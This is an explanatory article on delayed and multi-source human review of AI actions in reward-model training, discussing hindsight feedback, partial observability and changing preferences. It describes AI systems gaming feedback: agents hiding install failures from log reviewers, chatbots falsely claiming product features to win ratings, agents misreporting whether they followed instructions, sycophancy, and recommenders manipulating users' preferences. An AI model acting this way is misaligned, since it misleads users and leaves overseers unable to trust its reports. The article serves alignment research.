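# Delayed and Multi-Source Human Review of AI Actions

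## What delayed and multi-source review is

Delayed and multi-source review means asking more than one person to judge what an AI system did, at least some of them well after the event. The usual practice is for someone to read a chatbot's reply or watch a software agent finish a job, then immediately click thumbs up or down or pick the better of two answers. Companies use these ratings to compare models and to train them, which affects how the next model behaves.

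This on-the-spot rating is immediate feedback. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that training on human judgments depends mostly on such feedback. It is easy to collect, but it arrives before anyone has acted on the advice or experienced the result. Delayed review is any judgment made some time afterwards, whether or not the reviewer knows the outcome. In multi-source review, people in different positions judge the same action, including the user and perhaps an expert or somebody the action affected. "Reviewer" here covers all of them, paid or not.

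### How a judgment becomes training

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's (2025) textbook of the same name divides into three steps. First, developers train a language model to answer questions rather than just continue a text. Next, they collect human preferences and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a reviewer would score an output. Finally, the language model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers' training program adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

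The preferences are usually comparisons. A reviewer sees two replies to the same prompt and says which is better, sometimes on a graded scale, though developers often reduce the grades to a plain win or loss before training. The reward model gives each reply a number, *r*. A formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model turns the gap between two numbers into the probability that a reviewer prefers reply A to reply B:

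$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two options have equal scores, the reward model assigns each a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95%. During training, the penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the reviewer's choice. The penalty is about 0.1 if that probability was 90% and 2.3 if it was 10%. Over many comparisons, training adjusts the scores to better match reviewers' choices.

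The reinforcement learning step then looks for the model that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where *x* is a prompt, *y* a reply, π the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy from before this stage. The second term measures how far the two have drifted apart, and β sets how much the drift counts. Developers need the brake because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want. Push hard enough on the score and the language model will find replies that score well without being any good, which is known as reward hacking.

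Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the same human comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. Anything the reviewers missed is therefore also missing from DPO's training data.

Neither method accounts for what happened next, because the label records only a choice between two texts. If reviewers tend to pick the reply that sounds finished over the one that is right, a good reward model will predict that tendency accurately, and every later step will work as designed. As Lambert notes, the preferred reply need not be correct, since reviewers only compare it with the alternative shown.

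Developers now also reward models for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, and use AI models as raters. But for much of what people ask of an assistant, no program can immediately determine whether the help was good, so human judgment is still useful.

Ordinary users supply little of that judgment. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, of which only 38,992, under 4%, contained any feedback. Much of it was no more detailed than "wrong". The researchers interviewed 16 regular users and identified four barriers to better feedback. One barrier, verifiability, is that people often cannot check an answer at the moment they could rate it.

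### One payroll edit, four reviews

Suppose that on a Monday, with payday coming that Friday, a manager asks an AI agent to put a new overtime rate into the company's payroll file. The agent edits 140 rows and reports that the new rate is in place. Six of those rows belong to night-shift staff whose contracts set a higher rate, and there the agent has replaced a correct figure with a wrong one.

The manager reads the report and approves the work at once. On Wednesday, she rates the work again from memory in a survey. A month later, an accountant goes through the file. A night-shift worker also complains that her pay is short.

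| Review | What the reviewer has seen | What the reviewer can judge | What the reviewer cannot know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager, at once | The agent's report | Whether the report answers her request | Whether all 140 rows are right; what Friday's payments will be |
| Manager, two days later | The same report, as she remembers it | The same, perhaps with more thought | The same; payday has not come |
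| Accountant, after a month | The file before and after, the contracts, the payments | Whether the payments match the contracts | What the manager told the agent, unless somebody kept the instruction; hours missing from the timesheets |
| Underpaid employee | Her payslip and her own working hours | That her pay is short, and what that cost her | Who or what caused it; how the other 139 rows fared |

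The employee has the strongest evidence of harm but knows the least about its cause, because a mistyped timesheet would have produced the same payslip. Tracing a late complaint to the earlier action responsible is the problem of credit assignment, which gets harder as more people and programs handle the file in between.

Her complaint is also volunteered, which matters for anyone who wants to train on it. A company knows how it drew the sample when it picks the cases and asks for ratings, but not when people choose what to comment on. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) includes this distinction in its classification of feedback. The other five night-shift workers may not have noticed the error, and if the agent had overpaid all six instead, the company might have received no complaints.

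The accountant has the most complete view, but even she may not be able to tell whether the agent did badly. If the manager never mentioned the night-shift contracts and the agent had no access to them, the fault lies partly in the request. She would need different documents to judge the agent than to judge the payments.

### Time, information and person

The four reviews differ in when the reviewer judges, what she has seen, and who she is. In practice these tend to change together, since people who review later have usually learned more and are often different people. But each can change on its own, and an experiment that changes two at once cannot show which one caused a difference in the results.

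Research on feedback has paid relatively little attention to timing. Metz and colleagues surveyed 141 papers and sorted human feedback along nine dimensions, including whether the person volunteers it and whether it concerns a single step or a whole episode. The nine do not include the delay between the action and the judgment. They do mention, under possible biases, that people may judge the same behaviour differently at different stages.

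A reviewer can wait before giving a rating and still learn little that is new. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) describes a browser tool for donating chatbot conversations to researchers. Its users can rate each reply as it arrives or give the whole conversation a thumbs up or down at the end. Users who wait have seen the rest of the chat, but not what came of it. The manager's Wednesday rating is a purer case, because she has learned nothing new about the payroll. She may have cooled down, thought of a question she should have asked, or forgotten details, but her rating still rests on her prediction that Friday will go well, which makes it foresight feedback even though it comes late.

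If the survey had reached her the following week, when she could see the six wrong payments, she would have been giving hindsight feedback, which is a judgment made after seeing an outcome. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this added information matters more than the delay itself. The paper introduces a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends, and again when it detects a later event that looks related, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel. Participants who revised their ratings said they did so because they had checked outside sources or reconsidered their options, rather than because of the passage of time alone. This is only tentative evidence, since it comes from eight people explaining their own changes of mind over two weeks. The extension also doesn't try to determine which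 of the two ratings is correct.

Evaluators can also get a form of hindsight without waiting for the real outcome. Liang and colleagues have a language model simulate what a user would do with a piece of advice and how it would turn out, and they show the result to the evaluator before asking for a rating. This takes only moments, and the main claimed benefit is that it reduces the AI's incentive to mislead. Whether a simulated outcome is a fair substitute for a real one is a separate question.

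The full record of what the AI did is a middle level between seeing only the reply and seeing the outcome. This level may matter most for agents, because an agent's closing report can differ from the work it did. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the general point that people cannot give informative feedback on examples that leave out part of the state of the world. It adds that limited time, attention or care can have the same effect even when everything is available. The manager could have opened the file on Monday, but she had 140 rows, a reassuring summary and other things to do.

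OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which two groups of people formed different impressions of the same model before its release. In April 2025 the company prepared an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, whose training included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update. It began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become markedly sycophantic, flattering people and endorsing their doubts and angry impulses. The company thinks the thumbs data probably contributed by weakening the main signal that had held sycophancy in check. Both groups judged the model without waiting for an outcome. They differed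 in information as well as in role, because the testers knew what the company wanted the model to be like and had spent a good deal of time with it. The testers' unease was easy to overrule because they had not named sycophancy as the problem.

A milder version of the same issue comes up whenever a developer collects comparisons. Lambert, crediting the researcher John Schulman, lists as an open question whether the person who wrote the prompt should also rate the replies. A reply can flatter that person more easily than a stranger, but a stranger may not know what the person needed.

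Adding people is also different from asking one person twice. If the accountant and the manager disagree about the payroll edit, it may be because they know or care about different things, whereas if the manager changes her own rating between Monday and Wednesday without learning anything new, much of the change is probably noise. Metz and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of disagreement in their formal definitions, but a company that averages all its ratings loses the distinction.

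### An early large case: recorded episodes at DeepMind

One of the larger efforts to judge AI behaviour after the fact dates from 2022. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind agents that move about a simulated 3D house and follow spoken-style instructions from a human player, such as putting an orange duck on a bedroom shelf. After each five-minute episode, raters scrubbed back and forth through the recorded video and dialogue and marked moments where the agent had made progress towards the goal or moved further from it. For example, they gave a positive mark when the agent picked up the duck and a negative one when it wandered into the wrong room.

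The raters left 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, about 14 per episode. Free-form episodes with different rooms and requests are hard to compare side by side, the usual method, so the team chose marks, which let them compare moments within a single episode. If a rater put a positive mark between two moments, the reward model learned, again using the Bradley–Terry formula, to assign a higher value to the later one. The agent's reward at each step was the change in that value, *U*(x_{t+1}) − *U*(x_t).

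In live sessions the resulting agent succeeded 89% of the time, which was 93% of the rate that human players reached in the same role and significantly better than an agent trained by imitation alone. However, the success rate came from immediate feedback. After each session, the person giving the instructions said whether it had gone well.

On the three dimensions, the raters judged later than the human player and saw the full record. They also saw how most tasks ended, because the video showed, for example, whether a duck was on the shelf. A recording of a payroll edit would not show how it turned out. The raters could not see anything that happened after the five minutes. Abramson and colleagues had a related worry that, because people tend to mark what looks good or bad locally, a reward model trained on their marks may produce "myopic agents" that are reluctant to take a step that looks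 like a setback, even when it is the only way to reach the goal. The review was multi-source in at most a weak sense, since episodes had 1.2 raters on average, most had just one, and all the raters did the same job from the same footage.

### The question for the evidence

The case for later and wider review rests on a comparison with what the people concerned would want if they knew everything relevant, including the contracts, the payments and the information the agent had. Nobody in the payroll office knows all of this. Researchers can approximate this fully informed judgment in a simulation, where they set the true value of each outcome themselves. Outside a simulation, they need a substitute. Being later doesn't by itself make a rating a good substitute, and neither does being consistent, since a reviewer can make the same mistake every time.

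So the evidence has to show whether waiting, or asking more people, brings the training signal closer to that fully informed judgment than an immediate rating would. It also has to show how serious the drawbacks are, since reviewers cost money, waiting delays training, and the extra judgments may contradict one another.

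## Formal arguments for waiting until the outcome is known

Liang and colleagues have turned the case for waiting into mathematics. They divide time into two phases: the user talks with the AI up to step *k*, then acts on what she heard. Advice has no value of its own in this account. Its value lies in what happens to her afterwards, so they define her utility as the sum of her rewards from step *k* on:

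$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t; \theta)$$

Here *s* is the state of the world at each step, *a* is what the user does, θ stands for her preferences, and *r* is how good that step is for her. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now.

Immediate feedback can rest only on a prediction of this sum, which Liang and colleagues call the foresight value:

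$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s_k \sim b(\cdot \mid z_k)}\left[EU(s_k, z_k)\right]$$

The symbol *z* is the user's state of mind at the end of the conversation, and *b* is what she then believes about the world. *EU* is her expected utility if the world is in state *s* and she acts as someone in state of mind *z* would. The AI's words helped to produce *z*, and with it *b*, so an AI trained on this value can raise its score either by improving the user's prospects or, often more easily, by making her think they are better.

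The hindsight value differs in one place:

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s_k \sim P^W}\left[EU(s_k, z_k)\right]$$

The state of the world now comes from *P^W*, the estimate of a separate predictor, or "world model", that has not read the conversation. When the reviewer waits for a real outcome, that outcome replaces the estimate. The formula still includes the user's state of mind because the AI's words affect what she does, as they should, since good advice works by leading to good decisions. But the AI's words no longer affect the estimate of how a given decision turns out.

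One of the paper's shopping tasks shows the difference. A customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and the shop has none. Buying an unsuitable set scores −1, buying nothing scores 0, and buying a suitable one at the lowest price scores 1. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells her that one set has 8K, and she becomes 95% sure of it. She now expects a score of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, whereas she would expect 0 with an honest chatbot, so immediate feedback favours the lie. A simulator with the correct product list scores the lie at −1. Even a poor simulator, which wrongly gives the set 8K in 30% of its runs, scores the lie at 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, which is still below the 0 for honesty.

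The argument works even if the simulator is inaccurate, because the chatbot can't influence it. The chatbot can persuade the customer to raise her estimate to 95%, but nothing it says to her will change the simulator's estimate of 30%.

However, the lie would win again if the simulator gave the set 8K in more than half its runs. Simulated hindsight removes the AI's incentive to make the user falsely optimistic. But the AI still chooses the advice, so training could push it towards recommending whatever the simulator overrates, even though it cannot change the simulator's errors.

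### How many steps to wait

The consequences of an action can go on indefinitely, and a reviewer has to judge at some point. Liang and colleagues therefore ask how much a comparison between two AI policies can change if the reviewer sees only the first *N* steps. Their answer is that the error is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

where the bracket is the gap between the highest and lowest possible reward in a single step. The first reward that the reviewer misses has weight γ^(N+1), the next has weight γ^(N+2), and so on, and these weights add up to γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ). In the worst case, one policy earns the highest reward at every missing step and the other earns the lowest.

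They then put this bound into the Bradley–Terry formula, with an added factor β for how reliably the reviewer picks the better option. The table is calculated with γ = 0.9, a reward range of 1 and β = 1. Its last column is for two actions that are equally good in the long run, so a reviewer with unlimited hindsight would choose between them at random.

| Steps seen (*N*) | Largest possible error | How often the reviewer might favour one of the two |
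|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | Up to 99.99% of the time |
| 10 | About 3.1 | Up to 96% |
| 43 | About 0.1 | Up to 52% |

With these numbers, two policies can differ by at most 10 over all time, so waiting 43 steps brings the possible error below 1% of that total. The wait grows quickly if later consequences matter more, and at γ = 0.99 it takes 458 steps to reach the same 1%.

The formula doesn't specify how long a step is. If each step is a monthly payday, 43 steps take more than three and a half years, which no developer would wait for. But this is a worst case, and most payroll mistakes show up on the first payday. Liang and colleagues treat ordinary immediate feedback as the *N* = 0 case, but an immediate reviewer still predicts what will happen later, and her prediction may be a good one. So the bound measures how wrong her prediction could be, and her actual error may be smaller.

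The result also requires that the reviewer's preferences stay fixed, that she can see the outcomes, and that she is noisily rational, which means that her mistakes are random and become rarer as the gap between the options grows. A reviewer who consistently favors the worse option would not become more accurate by seeing more steps.

The last of these fails even in the paper's own study with human shoppers. Participants who bought something learned whether it met their requirements, but those who bought nothing got no further information. A customer whom a chatbot scares away from a good television likewise never finds out that it would have suited her. If a payroll agent wrongly told the manager that her change was impossible, she too would see no outcome that revealed the mistake. Waiting would not supply the missing outcome in these cases, though a simulator could.

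### When reviewers see only part of what the AI did

Even when the outcome is in plain view, the action behind it may not be. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied reviewers who see only part of what an AI did, such as the log of a software agent's work. In their model the reviewer receives an observation *o*, forms a belief *B* about which sequence of events *s* lies behind it, and rates the average return she expects under that belief:

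$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s)) \, G(s')$$

*G* is the true return of a sequence, and *G*_obs is how good the sequence looks to the reviewer. Standard RLHF treats the ratings as if the reviewer had seen everything, so it trains the AI to maximise *G*_obs.

Lang and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. In *deceptive inflation*, the AI gets a better rating by making the reviewer overestimate its work more than she would overestimate the best policy's. In *overjustification*, the AI gives up real value to stop the reviewer from underestimating it. The researchers prove that, when a given state always produces the same observation, a trained policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these faults, provided the truly best policy doesn't also look best.

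In their main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on its graphics cards. The drivers are worth 1 and CUDA a further 10, while a failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5. The agent can suppress error messages by adding a few characters to its command. Hiding a failure this way subtracts a further *r*, because the user dislikes the concealment.

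The reviewer sees only the log. When the log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, there are two explanations. Either the agent stopped after the drivers, for a total of 1, or it tried CUDA, failed and hid the failure, for a total of −4 − *r*. If the reviewer suspects the second with probability *p*, the silent log looks to her as if it is worth 1 − *p*(5 + *r*). A failure in plain view is worth −4. Hiding failures therefore earns better ratings whenever

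$$p < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

With *r* = 5, the threshold is 50%. If the agent failed and hid the failure, the true total is −9, but a reviewer who is only 20% suspicious would value the silent log at −1.

A more suspicious reviewer doesn't solve the problem. If the chance of installing CUDA successfully is below one in three, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. But to a reviewer whose suspicion is above the threshold, stopping looks too much like a hidden failure, so training favours overjustification, where the agent makes the bad attempt and logs it openly.

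Waiting helps little here. Suppose that a month later the user tries to run a program that needs CUDA and finds that CUDA is missing. She still can't tell which explanation is right, because CUDA would be missing under either one. Her later rating will be more accurate only if the failed attempt left some other trace, such as a damaged system, or if somebody kept the commands.

In the paper's second example, the agent's task is to install the programming language Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the log is silent when NumPy installs correctly, so silence means either that the installation succeeded or that the agent never tried. The agent can also ask for a long report, which proves success but annoys the user. With a 90% chance of success and a penalty of 1 for the long report, the best-rated policy is to skip NumPy if the reviewer is more than 70% confident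 that silence means success, and to produce the unwanted report if she is less confident. Unlike in the first example, waiting solves the problem here, because the user will find out whether NumPy is installed the first time she needs it.

Reviewing an action again later corrects a rating when the possible explanations for what the reviewer first saw lead to different results, and she will notice the difference. In the payroll case, the six wrong rows show up on payslips. But if the agent had also copied the payroll file to a folder that the whole company could open, Friday's payments would have looked the same.

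Rereading the same text later does not help either. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, tested AI agents with instructions about method, such as opening each of fifty files individually. Agents often agreed and then processed the files in one batch. Nine people who read only the agents' text failed to identify any of the 15 sessions in which the agent had followed the instruction, and they agreed with one another little more than chance would predict. Shin explains this with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality, and concludes that no reader could detect the gap between what agents say and what they do from text alone. The theorem shows only that rereading cannot add information the text lacks, though a particular text may still contain clues. In either case, the remedy is the log of what the agent did, which is as useful on the first day as after a month.

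Later checks might still help indirectly by teaching reviewers how suspicious to be. Lang and colleagues show that a perfect reasoner who knew exactly how the AI behaves would give accurate ratings on average, even if she observed nothing. No real reviewer is in that position, but if an audit found hidden failures behind, say, 40% of silent logs, reviewers would have a better estimate of *p* for the next silent log.

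### Correcting for what the reviewer believed

A developer who knew what each reviewer saw and believed could try to adjust the ratings to account for it. This works in some cases, but where it fails, collecting more ratings of the same kind does not help.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Suppose the reviewer thinks the two cases are equally likely, and both are actually worth 11. Her ratings would be the same if one were worth 111 and the other −89, because the average is still 11. A developer could not learn which pair of values is correct from any number of ratings, and training on the wrong pair could teach the agent to suppress errors every time. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. The NumPy example has no ambiguity, so ratings plus a correct model of the reviewer's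 beliefs are enough to recover the true values. Lang and colleagues also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the model of her beliefs cause only small errors in the result.

They tested the correction on four versions of these examples with a simulated reviewer. Ordinary training found the best policy in none of them, and corrected training found it in three. Some ambiguity remained in the fourth version and in one of the three successes, which they attributed to luck.

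A full probability for every possible history is more than any real person has in her head. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore assume that people judge by a limited number of features, each with a weight for how much they care about it. The return is the weighted sum of the features that are really present, while the rating is the weighted sum of the features that the reviewer believes are present. They show that the ambiguity disappears when the reviewer's beliefs, taken across everything she reviews, cover all the combinations of features that can actually occur. ("Cover" has a technical meaning from linear algebra: every possible combination must be a weighted sum of combinations that she has believed in.)

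This condition gives a further reason to collect hindsight feedback. Suppose the payroll manager cares about two features, whether the agent's report looks complete and whether staff receive the right pay. On Mondays she takes a complete report as a sign that the pay is right, so in her mind the two always go together. However many Monday ratings she gives, a developer can learn only the sum of the weights she puts on the two features, and can't tell whether she cares about pay or about tidy reports. After a few paydays she will have come across complete reports with wrong pay, and the developer can use her ratings of those cases to separate the weights.

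Lang and Forré point out, however, that a reviewer can see the full record and still misjudge it. Their example is an attempted mathematical proof, which a person may read in full without being able to tell whether it is correct. They suggest using large AI models to approximate what reviewers believe, but offer no experiments to support this. Lang and colleagues mention the simpler option of combining many cheap ratings based on partial views with a few expensive ones from reviewers who see everything.

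### When the AI changes the person who judges

So far the user's preferences have been assumed to be fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each move. They add θ, the person's "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. It can change at every step, and the AI's actions can affect how it changes. They call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. In this model, the same event can have different rewards, depending on which of the person's cognitive states is used to evaluate it.

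In one example, a recommendation system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone, which counts as zero. Bob initially hates the idea and scores each showing at −100. But a showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each one at +100. Suppose the system shows him three in a row.

| Who judges the three showings | Total |
|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 |
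| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +300 |

A delayed review by the final Bob gives the system its best possible score. He has seen the outcome, has had time to think, and is sincere, but he is also a product of the action he is judging. Liang and colleagues' argument gives no protection here, because the AI has changed what Bob wants without distorting his forecast of the outcome.

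The story, rather than the numbers in the table, makes the first Bob seem obviously right. If the system were coaxing Bob into exercise that he dreaded and came to love, the table could be the same, and most people would side with the later Bob. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure alone is sometimes not enough to determine which self should count.

A person's initial preferences can also be a poor guide. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but being one would make him miserable. An AI that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he loses 10 points per step once he has become a poet.

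The paper compares eight objectives that a developer might give the AI, each of which answers the question of whose judgment counts.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each step | The AI gains by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so manipulation can pay even within a single step |
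| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | It can lock in her old preferences, or lead her into a life she comes to hate |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person she would have become without the AI | The AI can't help her improve on that path, and may still influence her in unwanted ways |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided the AI leaves the course of her preferences unchanged | There may be almost nothing the AI can do |
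| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | It can favour clickbait, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of her that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick, and pursuing that version's wishes can still turn her into someone else |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become, each of which must find the AI at least as good as no AI | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

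Delayed review by the user most resembles the final-reward row. Carroll and colleagues also put ordinary RLHF for language models in that row, because a rater compares replies after reading them, when any persuasion has already happened. Immediate feedback therefore has the problem of a retrospective judge too. A delay changes how long the influence has to work and whether it has time to wear off.

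Both effects appear in the Bob example. In the middle row of its table, showing him conspiracy theories yields no net reward over two steps, because −100 and +100 cancel out, but a positive reward over three. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for simple settings with two possible sets of preferences. If the changed person can be made happier on average than the original ever could, changing her will produce more real-time reward once the AI plans far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues' bound supports looking as far ahead as possible, but when preferences can change, a longer view also gives manipulation more time to increase reward, and it may lead to reward hacking over many steps. However, a longer view lowers the score of clickbait, which does well at first but loses the user's trust later.

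The more hopeful possibility is that the influence wears off before the review. In the model, Bob returns to his original state if the system leaves him alone for one step, so after a break he would score the episode at −300. Real influence can last much longer. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. That change was presumably for the better, so a reviewer's change of mind isn't evidence of manipulation.

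One could also avoid choosing a single self. Tomašev and colleagues point to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who proposes weighing the values of a person's past, present and future selves. But if the first and last Bob have equal weight, his totals cancel to zero. Any other answer depends on the weights, so people would still have to agree on those.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reply to Carroll and colleagues more directly. They object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in most real situations, and that influence on people's preferences is natural and unavoidable. They would let the final self judge, but only if other conditions are also met. The two that matter most here are that the AI must stay within limits on how far and how fast it shifts a person's preferences relative to a baseline, such as leaving her alone, and that it must not be expected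 to make her factual beliefs less accurate.

This combination handles Bob's case sensibly. His final self approves, but the system has used false beliefs to move him a long way from where he would otherwise have been. An exercise coach would pass the belief test and might pass the influence test, depending on how much change the rules allow. The proposal is weakest on that limit. Kanwal and Tran offer a sketch and leave open how to measure preferences, how much influence is too much and what the baseline should be. They accept that leaving people alone is the wrong baseline for someone whose existing path is harmful, such as an addict. Their proposal does make clear that a delayed rating needs evidence about how the reviewer came to hold her view.

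### Would an outside reviewer solve it?

If the AI has influenced the user, an obvious remedy is to ask someone who has never dealt with it. Bob became a conspiracy theorist while using the AI, but a stranger reviewing his viewing history would not have been influenced in this way.

How much an outside evaluator helps depends on what the evaluator looks at. Liang and colleagues note that a separate evaluator's beliefs can also be influenced, because the evaluator forms them from the same interaction. Someone who reads the television chatbot's confident claim about 8K may believe it just as the customer did. An outsider who checks the product list or watches the set being unpacked can judge the claim much better, but so can the customer once she has the set at home. Most of the improvement in this case therefore comes from knowing the outcome.

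Outsiders have more to add when the user's preferences have changed. They can still say that a theory is false after Bob has stopped believing it is, and the factual condition in Kanwal and Tran's proposal needs someone who can do this to apply it. But letting an outsider decide whether Bob's new life is better for him means choosing the "privileged reward" in Carroll and colleagues' comparison, which replaces Bob's idea of what he ought to want with the outsider's. For example, an outsider who admired poetry could approve of everything the AI did to the miserable poet.

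The outsider may soon come under the AI's influence too, through people who use it. In the model that Tomašev and colleagues built, each person has an AI assistant, and her values move towards the assistant's picture of them, the values of the people around her and whatever suits current conditions. They describe "trust traps", in which a user and her assistant agree so well that she keeps relying on it while both lose touch with the world. Everyone in the model uses AI, but we can extend it to someone who doesn't. If she moved a tenth of the remaining distance towards her neighbours' values at each step, and nothing else affected her, she would cover about 65% of the original distance in ten steps. These rules are assumed rather than measured in real people, so they show only that second-hand influence is possible. It would matter most for an AI with hundreds of millions of users, because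 nearly all its potential reviewers know somebody who talks to it.

ParetoUD depends on whether every version of a person would accept what the AI did. A developer can check this with at least some of those versions by asking the user before the AI acts, at the time, and again later, which neither a single late rating nor an outsider's review can do. Bob's answers would range from −100 to +100 per showing. Averaging them would hide this disagreement, but the developer could see from their spread that the AI may have changed the person judging it.

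## Training experiments with early, late and forward-looking feedback

If the formal arguments are right, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings should learn to raise people's hopes, while one trained on ratings given after the outcome should learn to help them. Liang and colleagues tested this by training the same models twice, changing only what the reviewer knew when comparing the models' answers.

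### Hindsight from a simulated customer

In the study's three settings, a customer uses a chatbot to help her choose between three products in an online shop, three restaurants or three online courses. Each option has a price and eight features, such as a television's resolution or the freshness of a restaurant's fish. The chatbot has a table that lists each feature as present, absent or unspecified. The customer can't see this table, so she has to ask about the feature she needs.

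Her true utility follows the scoring in the earlier television example, with less credit for a suitable option that costs more than necessary:

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if she buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if her choice lacks the feature she needs} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a suitable option}}{\text{price she paid}} & \text{if her choice has it} \end{cases}$$

In one of the paper's examples, two televisions have the 8K resolution the customer wants, one priced at $1,438 and the other at $1,860. Buying the more expensive one scores 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77.

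A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, took the place of people in training. It played the customer, simulated the outcome and acted as the reviewer. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy from each, and then picked the shop with the better service. Under immediate feedback, it judged the service from the conversations alone. Under hindsight feedback, it first learned whether its purchases had the feature it needed. Liang and colleagues call this "partial hindsight" because the customer learns nothing about the options it turned down. They collected 10,000 comparisons for training in each setting and another 1,000 for validation, and tested the finished chatbots on 1,200 new cases.

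They trained some chatbots with DPO and others with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for the reinforcement learning step of RLHF. The table gives the shop results for Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta.

| Training | Feedback | Simulated customer's rating (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight, large simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
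| PPO | Hindsight, small simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight, large simulator | 0.35 | 0.18 |

After PPO training on immediate feedback, the simulated customers were almost perfectly satisfied, but their average score was −0.71. On average, they would have done better to leave the shop at once, which scores 0. Since the worst possible score is −1, at least 71% of them bought something unsuitable. Hindsight feedback raised the average to 0.18, which is still modest.

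Immediate feedback did more damage under PPO than under DPO. One would expect this if the feedback itself causes the damage, because PPO keeps producing and scoring new answers, which leaves more room for reward hacking than DPO's fixed set of comparisons. With hindsight feedback, the two methods reached the same utility.

The small simulator was the chatbot's own underlying model, a tenth the size of the large one. It predicted outcomes less accurately but still produced most of the improvement, as the formal argument would suggest. When Liang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B in the restaurant and course settings, immediate feedback again increased satisfaction while utility fell, and hindsight feedback increased utility.

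Further training meant to improve a simulator can make it less accurate, however. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) describes a language model that predicted the chance of a hazard to within 2.4 percentage points on average. Training it further on comparisons from a truthful judge, using the Bradley–Terry formula, moved between 33 and 43 percentage points of its probability onto outcomes that never occur. Training on the outcomes themselves moved no more than 1.4 points. Liang and colleagues used existing models as simulators, so their results don't have this problem, but training those simulators on human preferences in this way could introduce it.

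Partial hindsight also left room for the chatbot to mislead customers. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A has them for 950 dollars and option B has them for 770, but the table doesn't specify whether option C, at 584 dollars, has them. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback falsely claimed that C had adjustable racks, while the one trained on hindsight feedback said that only A was suitable. The customer bought A, for a utility of about 0.81. A reviewer with partial hindsight would learn that the racks adjust but not that she had overpaid by 180 dollars. A reviewer with full information about all three options ("oracle hindsight") would notice the overpayment.

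The additional training used only shopping conversations, but it also affected how the models behaved in other settings. Liang and colleagues gave the Llama-3-8B chatbots several standard tests of truthfulness and privacy.

| Test | Before training | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustLLM, average accuracy on hallucination tasks (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
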